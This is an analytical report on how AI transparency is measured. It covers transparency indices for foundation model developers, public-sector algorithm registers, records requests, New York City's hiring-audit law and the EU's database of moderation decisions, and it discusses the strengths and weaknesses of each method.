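| Share of indicators satisfied | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
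|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

A scientist who wants to know how companies build models would learn much more from DeepSeek, while a regulator worried about misuse would learn more from OpenAI. Which company is more transparent therefore depends on who is asking, and the total score cannot reflect that. Greif's work on the subjects of transparency would suggest the same dependence on the audience.

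The index weights every question equally, so a company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, and one for publishing what its model cost, which only IBM and Writer did. A subject therefore counts for more when the team asks more questions about it. The team asks 12 about how companies acquire data and three about accountability.

Companies also get credit for inaccurate disclosures, because none of the five steps tests whether a disclosure is true. If IBM's model had really cost 20 million dollars, its score would be the same.

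In 2025 the team began to award a point to a company that says it lacks some information and names the party that has it. This is reasonable, because a developer that rents computers may not know how much electricity they used. But Writer scored 100 percent on usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Writer had told the team that it did not have this information from the businesses that deploy its models, and the new rule probably explains part of its score. Anyone who saw only the score would assume that Writer had published the data. The rule came partly out of discussions with companies, so they had some influence on how they would be scored.

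A fixed list also gives companies a reason to disclose what is on it and neglect the rest. OpenAI has published much more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health, but no indicator covers that, so OpenAI earned no points for it. IBM, the top scorer, formatted almost all its answers like the examples the team had supplied, which makes them easy to compare but also suggests IBM wrote them with the scoring in mind. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores. They also publish the report behind every score, so others can check the scoring.

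Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the index. A fact that a company published for Stanford's index is as useful to outsiders as any other. Low scores are harder to interpret, because they may mean that a company is secretive or that its staff lacked time to complete the form.

### The case for measuring anyway

The index's creators are aware of many of these problems. Wan and colleagues argue that the vagueness of transparency as an idea holds back progress, whereas a measure shows where companies stand and gives them a target. Bommasani and colleagues add that an index helps employees who want their company to be more open, and makes it easier for journalists, customers and investors to apply pressure. They also defend changing an index over time. The Human Development Index, which compares living conditions across countries,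 changed repeatedly in response to academic criticism and is still widely trusted.

There is some evidence that indices influence companies. Companies published new information for the 2024 edition, for example. Sixteen companies had promised the White House that they would protect their models from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups of companies differ. Bommasani and colleagues also cite Kogen's study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression in 2018. Kogen interviewed people at 11 of the companies and at 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies.

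In Stanford HAI's 2023 launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve, but for some it hasn't been enough. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little to gain from reaching the top. The scores are consistent with this guess about their motives.

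Legal duties may do more to increase disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team matched several indicators to the official template for that summary. It expected scores to rise in the next edition as a result.

The case for measuring disclosure is stronger for individual indicators than for the total score, because individual findings don't depend on how the indicators are weighted. It is useful to know, for example, that nine of 13 companies name their supplier of computing power and that none reports the overlap between its training data and its tests.

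### Letting language models do the scoring

Experts worked for a year to produce just 13 scores. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the process and scored 50 models for less than three dollars in total. Their program searches the web for a model's public documentation. Three language models then each label the information on a given subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides.

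Model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, are inconsistent enough to support the case for a common format. The researchers found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

The Atlas also has unequal weights. Safety tests, severe risks and measures to reduce risk make up 49 of its 100 points, while the three groups of indicators on risks and mitigations in the Stanford index account for 15. This emphasis affects the results. Documentation was weakest on whether models deceive people, which is worth 4 points per model. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points on it.

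xAI scored about 80 percent on the Atlas, which put it among the leaders, and 14 in the Stanford index, where it tied for last. The two teams may have scored different models. Stanford used Grok 3, and the Atlas researchers reviewed the documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrates on how the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attacks. That is the kind of information that the Atlas weights heavily. Nobody can tell from the two totals how much of the gap comes from better documentation and how much from the different criteria.

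Scoring errors are another possible cause. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, and Stanford's experience with irrelevant search results shows why one is needed. Taking the majority vote of three models reduces errors only if the models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, such as giving credit for the same vague paragraph, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Newer language models may be more accurate, but someone would still have to check a sample by hand.

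Even perfect scoring would measure only what companies write. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies might tailor their disclosures to raise their scores, and hope that comparisons between companies and over time will reveal this. Such comparisons would expose a company that describes its safety tests at length but says little about its data. They would not show whether a detailed description is false.

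### Missing evidence and planned tests of validity

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index that measures how far the people affected by AI can shape it. Transparency is one of its four equally weighted parts, alongside participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, and accountability. The index also shows the uncertainty that remains when researchers find no evidence that a company does something.

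Suppose that one part has ten indicators, and that researchers find evidence on four of them, for which a company earns 3 points out of 4. Its score on the known indicators is 0.75. If the other six are all zero, the score is 3/10, or 0.3, and if the company would get full marks on all six, it is 9/10, or 0.9. In general, if researchers have evidence on a share *c* of the indicators and the average score on those is *s*, then:

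lowest possible score = *cs*

highest possible score = *cs* + (1 − *c*)

The pilot found evidence on about 40 percent of the indicators for OpenAI, which scored 0.32 on those, and on about 28 percent for Anthropic, which scored 0.20. If the evidence is spread evenly over the index's four parts, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. The pilot therefore gives almost no reason to rank one above the other.

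The Stanford team counts missing evidence as zero, which is easier to defend when scoring transparency than when scoring a practice such as public consultation. A company may consult the public without leaving a record, but if researchers search thoroughly and find no disclosure on a topic, the company has not been very transparent about it.

Mushkani also sets out how to test whether such an index is valid and reliable. Two people should separately code a sample of the evidence. Researchers should remove one part of the index at a time and check whether the ranking changes. The scores should correlate with those of other transparency indices, but not perfectly, since a perfect correlation would mean that the new index added nothing. The paper gives no results for these tests.

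The published figures allow a crude version of the last test. Six companies appear in both the pilot and the 2025 Stanford index, which makes 15 pairs. In 13 pairs, one company is clearly ahead in the pilot results, and the same company is ahead in the Stanford index in nine of those. Unrelated rankings would match in about half. Nine is more than that, but six companies are too few for strong evidence, and the pilot scores cover much more than transparency.

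### When hospital staff and patients rank the indicators

AI researchers chose the indicators for all three indices. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what they wanted to know about AI used in medical care. The group included health professionals, patients, administrators, software developers and medical students. Each of the six workshops had 20 to 29 participants. At the start, 13 of 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

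The first workshop used open questions so that participants could raise their own concerns. For the second, the researchers drew 26 possible indicators from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and the Stanford index. Participants classified each as essential, useful or accessory, without considering feasibility.

Respondents' highest priority was being able to ask for a human to review an automated decision, which 84 percent called essential. The figure was 68 percent each for explaining the main factors behind a result, documenting the training data and stating how confident the model is, and 4 percent for environmental impact. These percentages would fit a group of 25, in which 84 percent is 21 people and 4 percent is one.

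The Stanford and Atlas researchers set quite different priorities:

| Subject | Stanford index | Atlas | Geneva participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 of 100 points | 15 of 100 points | 68% called its documentation essential |
| Energy and environment | 3 points | 1 point | 4% called it essential |
| Human review of a decision | 0 points | 0 points | 84% called it essential |

Human review isn't information, so it isn't transparency as this report defines it. A hospital could reconsider every decision without publishing anything about its software, and a hospital that published everything could still refuse to reconsider any. Mushkani's index counts ways to appeal under accountability. The Geneva participants seem to have cared less about this distinction than about being able to do something if the software was wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues make a similar argument, that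 transparency is meaningful only when it connects to actions people can take.

Who picks the indicators therefore affects what an index measures, as well as the weight each indicator gets. AI researchers asked what outsiders need to know about a company and its model, and produced a long list of technical and corporate facts. People who work or receive treatment in a hospital gave priority to what happens to a single decision. Both priorities are reasonable, but a company could do very well on one list and badly on the other, even though both are meant to measure transparency.

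The Geneva ranking should not be treated as the correct one. The participants were volunteers at a single hospital, and they sorted cards that the researchers had prepared, although human review had already come up in the open discussion. The setting also matters, because people thinking about a diagnosis may have little interest in a model's electricity use, while residents near a data centre would probably rank it much higher.

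The minimum transparency that participants required also varied with the use, from about 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 10 for a public information chatbot to more than 7.7 for software that influences treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what technical explanations can and cannot do made no detectable difference, though Bjelogrlic and colleagues caution that a longer one might have. They recommend that other institutions repeat their method instead of adopting their numbers.

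Mushkani similarly advises organisations that buy AI to use an index as a checklist and pay less attention to the headline ranking. A hospital could pick the items its staff and patients consider essential and ask each supplier for the documents behind them. The hospital would have to arrange human review itself, because that depends on how it uses the model and not on anything the supplier could publish.

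## Studies of government algorithm registers

Algorithm registers cover the systems that public bodies use, while the Stanford index covers companies that build models. If the city had a good register, a claimant at the benefits office could look up the fraud software before it scored her.

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites later counts of 69 active registers and similar databases worldwide in 2024, and 34 registers in the EU in 2025. Many governments still have none. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries. Governments in 35 of them used AI in at least one area, but only three had a compulsory list of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

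Most studies of registers use content analysis, in which researchers read the entries, sort the contents into categories and count the items in each. The method requires few resources, and anyone can repeat it because the entries are public, but it covers only what officials have written down.

### How a register works

If the benefits office were in a Dutch city, an official would first have to decide whether the fraud software belongs in the national register, which the Dutch government launched in 2022. The register has three categories: high-risk AI systems as defined by the EU's AI Act (A), other "impactful" algorithms (B), and anything an organisation publishes for another reason (C). The Ministry of Economic Affairs has reported two systems in category A, ten in B and nine in C.

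The official then fills in a form with four sections: general information, responsible use, how the system works, and metadata. The entry appears on a national website, which has also held Amsterdam's entries since January 2025.

No law requires the office to do any of this. Ministries promised parliament that they would register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In a letter that September, however, the interior ministry decided against a statutory duty for the time being, preferring to develop standards that independent auditors could check (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

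Each organisation writes the register entries for the systems it uses, and nobody else has to confirm that they are correct. The ministry asked the government's audit service to test the register's quality and completeness. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) describes a narrower task of finding out how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they fill in the form, which would not establish whether the entries are correct.

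The Dutch register grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to more than 1,300 in April 2026. Das and Guha counted 1,507 that summer.

Britain has made registration compulsory for central government. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues date the requirement to 2024, three years after the standard first appeared. According to the *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the standard mainly covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public. Each record has a plain summary for general readers and a more detailed part for experts.

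*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 125 British records were public by April 2026. Departments had met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but a department could meet the target even if it had overlooked a tool in March. The target also excluded the many public bodies attached to departments.

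What a reader can learn depends on the form. Eurocities, a network of European cities, developed its own standard with nine cities, and Peljto and colleagues compare it with the Dutch one. Das and Guha's list of fields fills in part of the row on oversight:

| Subject | Dutch national standard | Eurocities standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No separate field, only a general one for data | Required field, separate from the data used in operation |
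| Bias | No specific question | Optional field on biases in the data and how the city compensates for them |
| Oversight | Fields for risks and legal basis, but none for appeals | Fields for monitoring, human intervention and ways to object |

Suppose the office trained its fraud model on past investigations, and its inspectors had concentrated on two poor districts. The model would probably learn to associate those districts with fraud. The Dutch standard would let the office list the facts it collects about each claimant without mentioning the old investigations. The Eurocities standard would require the office to describe those investigations, but the office could leave the question about bias blank.

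The Eurocities standard is better on all three subjects, but only in theory. Cities take part voluntarily and answer in free text, so one vague sentence about training data meets the standard. Neither standard has a place to attach a model card, which would give experts more detail than a summary for residents can.

### Which systems governments list

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) examined the eight entries that Amsterdam and Helsinki had registered by the following summer. Helsinki's five were mostly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's three covered automated parking checks, the sorting of complaints about public spaces, and a model that estimated who was illegally renting out a home to tourists. Neither city listed any system for detecting welfare fraud or for policing. Amsterdam had also removed two entries for unclear reasons, including one for a system that monitored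 social distancing during the pandemic.

Cath and Jansen were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility. They worried that a list of dull, useful tools could make a city's use of AI look harmless and distract people from asking whether the city should use it at all. They called this "ethics theater".

They slightly overstate how harmless the listed systems were, since the rental model presumably influenced whose homes inspectors visited. Their point about scope is stronger. A city register covers only the city's own systems, so a resident could read every entry and learn nothing about police cameras or commercial scanning cars on the same street.

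Peljto and colleagues report that Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of Dutch registers, *Algorithm Registers: A Box-Ticking Exercise or Meaningful Tool for Transparency?*, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Some may have had nothing to register, but readers could not distinguish them from municipalities that had left their algorithms unregistered. The share has probably fallen, since more than 500 government organisations now take part.

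Dutch members of parliament expressly asked for the register to include algorithms that select people for checks. Progress has been slow in the areas that matter most to benefit claimants. In 2025 the finance ministry reported that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms. Officials had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together to produce 35 entries. The agency that pays benefits would not finish until 2026.

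In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all of Canada's first federal register, which the government published in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The researchers could not find Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications, but it may be listed under another name. Peljto and colleagues similarly found no entries from Germany's federal police or federal criminal police on the two German platforms they studied.

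Governments have listed some of their most sensitive systems, at least where agencies have a legal duty to report. Cath and Jansen were too pessimistic in doubting that they ever would. The US federal inventory includes software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It has also included Hurricane Score, a Department of Homeland Security system whose errors, according to its entry, could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for the person it rates.

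Content analysis cannot reveal systems that nobody registered, but comparing a register with another list gives a hint. Das and Guha matched national registers against Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database of technology in government. Biologists use similar comparisons to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, make a second catch and see what share of it has marks. If the two lists were independent random samples of the same systems, then:

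total number of systems ≈ (entries in the register × entries in the database) ÷ entries in both

The last column below applies this formula to Das and Guha's figures:

| Country | National register | European database | In both | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 |

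The Dutch total is hard to believe, and the lists are clearly not random samples of the same set of systems. About 91 percent of the systems in the Dutch register are in operation, while 41 percent of those in the European database are pilots. Das and Guha also warn that they may have missed matches because of different names or languages, which would inflate the total. The comparison does show that a journalist who consults only the British register will miss most of the British systems in the European database, but it can't establish how many more are on neither list.

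### What the entries contain

Das and colleagues coded each of Canada's 409 entries with a framework for studying algorithms in public agencies. The framework covers the algorithm itself (its data, the kind of help it gives and its uncertainty), the organisation around it (resources, training and law), and the judgement of the people who use it. One researcher did the initial coding and then refined the categories with three colleagues.

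About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees. Officials mostly justified them as ways to save time or clear backlogs. They seldom explained how staff learned to use a system or recognise its failures, and many entries contained nothing about uncertainty. Almost a quarter did not specify the system's data practices.

The figure of 86 percent describes who uses the systems, not who is affected by them. Canadian border officers, for example, have a tool called Fuzzy Search that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its register entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically leads to extra screening.

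The findings about judgement and uncertainty are less firm than the 86 percent figure. Counting the answers in a field for primary users is simple, but deciding whether a description plays down uncertainty takes interpretation. Das and colleagues do not report how many entries fell into each of their categories of uncertainty, or how often separate coders would have agreed. The form also explains some of the gaps. They describe fields for such things as a system's capabilities, data sources, developer and results, but none for training or human review, so an official could complete every field honestly and still leave out what the researchers were looking for.

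Most other registers have the same gap. Das and Guha compared 16 registers and databases against 23 possible fields. All 16 had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the American inventory had a field for appeals, and only the American and Dutch registers had one for risks.

A longer form also tends to have more blanks. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields and an average completion rate of 55 percent, while Argentina's had five fields, all complete. An American entry therefore had roughly 11 or 12 answers on average and an Argentine one had five, although some American questions apply only to certain systems. A ranking by completion would put Argentina first, though a reader would probably learn less from its register.

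Peljto and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored two platforms in Germany, which has no national register. They turned the requirements in a 2025 proposal for such a register into a checklist and marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible for an outsider to judge. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities") lists systems in public administration. The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") mainly covers research and industry, so they were scoring it against requirements it was not designed to meet.

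| Goal | Platform | Yes | No | Partly | Could not judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish detailed information on each system | Marktplatz | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | Lernende Systeme | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Review the entries for quality | Marktplatz | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | Lernende Systeme | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Publish reports and allow feedback | Marktplatz | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| | Lernende Systeme | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

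The respectable scores for detailed information are misleading. Nine of the ten items that Lernende Systeme lacks concern risks and impact assessments, which a worried citizen would most want to read about. The checklist gives the Marktplatz a "yes" for having a data protection assessment and a "partly" for its result, although those fields were empty for every system the researchers analysed. Every item also has equal weight, so the Marktplatz loses as much for not showing an institution's logo as for not having a field for risk assessment. Both platforms are also marked down for not linking to the EU's database of high-risk systems, which was not yet open to the public. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge the problem of equal weights and say in the text which gaps are serious.

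Outsiders could not judge eight of the ten quality items for the Marktplatz, so they have almost no way to know whether anyone checks its entries.

Dutch entries also contained little information about risks. Nieuwenhuizen found that only 5 percent included a fundamental rights assessment, a study of how a system might affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The ideal figure may be well below 100 percent, since a program that times traffic lights hardly needs such an assessment. However, a reader who finds no assessment cannot tell whether the system did not need one or the organisation neglected to do it.

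### How entries change from year to year

A single edition of a register does not show what officials have removed. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the American inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The number of entries rose from 710 to 3,611 over that period. The entries had no permanent ID numbers, so the researchers used software to match them by title and description, then checked uncertain pairs by hand. They found 1,332 systems that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

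How an agency classifies a system determines what it has to disclose. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about monitoring, staff training and appeals only for systems in use that they classed as "high-impact". Of 272 matched systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of the 28.

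The other 16 went into an intermediate category that did require a justification. The Justice Department justified all 32 of its entries in that category with the same sentence, which restated the official definition. Some of the changes may have been correct, because the government had revised its definitions, but readers cannot tell which ones from a copied sentence.

Information also disappeared from the entries for systems that stayed on the list. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but in 2025 it left the question blank. The 2024 entry for Hurricane Score mentioned both false positives and bias, and described an established process for contesting a result. The next entry mentioned only false positives, and according to it the law ruled out an appeal. Neither department explained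 the changes.

For four questions that agencies had to answer in both years, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Overall trends may therefore reflect paperwork in two departments more than openness across the government. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers on risk for most of its systems and moved the rest to categories that did not require them, but the combined file from April 2026 does not show these changes.

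Comparing entries can also expose contradictions. Two offices in the Justice Department listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only one classed it as high-impact. Unless the offices use the scores very differently, one of them is wrong. But content analysis cannot detect an error that officials repeat consistently. Checking whether an entry is true requires comparing it with the software and with what staff do. Das and colleagues cite a review in which the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories.

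An entry can also be true but deliberately vague. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator told Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because companies could use the details to undermine its oversight. This is a legitimate concern, but residents have to trust the regulator's judgement about what to leave out.

### Whether anyone uses the registers

Dutch oversight authorities and watchdog groups, which might be expected to use the registers, told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use to them. Accountability needs critical audiences like these, and she concluded that registers meant to support outside scrutiny should be written for such intermediaries. The Dutch interior ministry still describes citizens as the main audience, although it says that regulators and researchers increasingly use the register. For example, de Troya and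 colleagues have used entries as material for workshops.

Neither German platform gives readers a clear way to comment on an individual system, so those who spot a problem may have nowhere to report it. A welfare adviser who noticed that the entry for the fraud software was out of date could send general feedback about the website, with no assurance that it would reach the benefits office.

Floridi had argued that the possibility of being watched can be enough to make officials behave better. Cath and Jansen replied that watching the powerful often fails to hold them to account. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews suggest a benefit that does not require anyone to be watching. She found that filling in the form makes civil servants ask whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues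 report similar findings from six case studies of Dutch public organisations. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's team for digital rights and ethics, also says that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own systems.

Officials who must state a system's legal basis on a register form have to find one. This effect is the best reply to the charge of ethics theater, and it gives governments another reason to design the form carefully. The Canadian form, for example, has no field for human review, so it doesn't prompt officials to look into it.

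The evidence for this benefit comes largely from officials describing their own work, who may be inclined to think their paperwork was worthwhile. An official can also ask whether a system is lawful and then change nothing. Municipalities that registered nothing would not have benefited. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could have a government choose at random which offices register first, then count how many systems each group changes or abandons over the following year. They would need the offices' internal records for this, because the register can omit cases where it worked well. If an official filled in the form, realised that the fraud software had no legal basis and shut it down before publication, the case would not appear in the register.

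## Records requests, compliance checks and outside audits

Officials write the entries in an algorithm register, so a reader who doubts an entry has to check it against other sources. She could request the underlying documents under freedom-of-information law, and researchers can learn something even from a refusal.

### Why records requests fail

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, the legal scholars who defined "meaningful transparency", requested records about predictive programs from American agencies. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they write that such requests fail because of contracts and trade secrets, or because nobody created the records.

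Agencies buy much of their software, so what they can disclose depends partly on their contracts. If a benefits office has paid only for the right to use a fraud score, the supplier may keep the source code, the training data and any tests of accuracy, leaving the office unable to release them. The contract may also restrict what the office can do with the documents it has.

The supplier may claim that those documents are trade secrets, which records laws commonly exempt. The office has little reason to contest the claim, because its staff may not know enough about the software to judge what is secret and would risk a quarrel with a company they depend on. Courts have sometimes accepted similar secrecy. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consult a score for the risk of reoffending even though its developer would not reveal the formula.

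The third obstacle, which remains even if everyone is willing to cooperate, is that the information may not be in any document. Records laws generally give access only to existing documents. If a manager chose the cut-off of 70 in a meeting and nobody took minutes, a request cannot reveal the reason for it. Nor can a request reveal an error rate that nobody has calculated.

A city could remove the first obstacle by refusing to sign contracts that don't include design documents and test results. It could also make suppliers specify in advance what they consider secret and why. Neither step helps when officials kept no records. Those records will exist only if officials have to write down their decisions when they make them.

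A reply that the benefits office has no records could mean that nobody ever tested the software or that a clerk searched in the wrong place. The city of New Orleans gave the news organisation The Lens incomplete and inaccurate records in response to some of its requests. But if the benefits office really has no figures on errors, the requester has learned that the office has been refusing people without knowing how often the score is wrong.

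### Looking for audits that the law requires

A legislature can instead require organisations to publish information without waiting for a request. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, does this for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor compare the software's results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

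Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether job seekers could find these documents. In autumn 2023, they had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some 124 of the 391 had no openings in the city at the time. Others may have used no hiring software, been waiting for an auditor, or sent their notices by email. But violations are hard to identify mainly because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

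Under the city's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two shops buy the same program to score applications. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent, while the other does the reverse. Only the first shop needs an audit, and applicants can't tell which weighting a shop uses.

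Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell for certain from a missing report whether an employer has complied. The compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number the law covers, and the researchers know only the first number. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had published reports. The compliance rate would be 70 percent if the law covered 20 of those employers and 7 percent if it covered 200.

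The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had missed. One company said it used such software elsewhere but refrained from using it for New York jobs, so the law had affected its hiring without producing any document for a student to find.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, released in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.

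Enforcement depended on complaints, but the comptroller found that 75 percent of test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Applicants who did not know that software had scored them had no reason to call. A lack of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The comptroller's review found defects in published audits, but it could not count the employers that failed to publish a required audit. Counting them requires finding out how each employer uses its software. The agency has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could help. It also has more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

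### What the published audits can establish

New York's audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not proof. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

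Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Before their study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In interviews for a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results therefore probably look better than the full set would.

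For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an audit may contain a dozen ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent.

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have had. If the software selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to the group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then:

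lowest possible rate = *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*)

highest possible rate = (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose that 20 people in the example did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.08. By this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that gave the number of people with missing data. This is a worst case, since the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these people resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

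Many audits also contained little information about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the software treats real people.

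Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits that uses a standard format and keeps old versions. They found employers replacing the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to follow a tool over time.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU already has a central collection of online platforms' content moderation decisions. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, suspend an account or otherwise restrict content. Platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. Since February 2024, this duty has extended beyond the largest platforms.

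In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined both the form and the entries. In January 2024 the form had 33 fields for the content of a decision. If a shopping site removed an advertisement for a fake watch, for example, its entry could specify the type of restriction, whether the watch broke the law or only the site's own terms, the countries where the decision applied, and whether software detected the advertisement or decided to remove it.

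Platforms must fill in eight of the 33 fields in every case. Another 11 are compulsory in certain circumstances, eight are optional, and the instructions were unclear about the other six. Most fields offer a fixed list of answers, which makes entries easy to count but leaves little room for the details of a case. In the one compulsory free-text field, platforms must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision. An entry does not include the post itself, so nobody can tell from the database whether the platform was right to remove it.

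The database also had no field for how to contest a decision, although users must receive that information. A good database entry therefore does not prove that the user received a good explanation.

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted 52 percent of them, TikTok 17 percent (roughly 22 million decisions) and X 0.03 percent (roughly 40,000). Platforms attributed 99.8 percent of all decisions to breaches of their own terms and 0.2 percent to illegal content.

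X's low figure might mean that it moderates very little, fails to report decisions, or counts them differently. Kaushal and colleagues caution that a low number of entries does not by itself prove a breach of the law, much as Wright and colleagues could not infer one from a missing audit. X also never reported using software to detect content. Kaushal and colleagues found this suspicious for such a large platform, but the database alone could not show whether X's reports were accurate.

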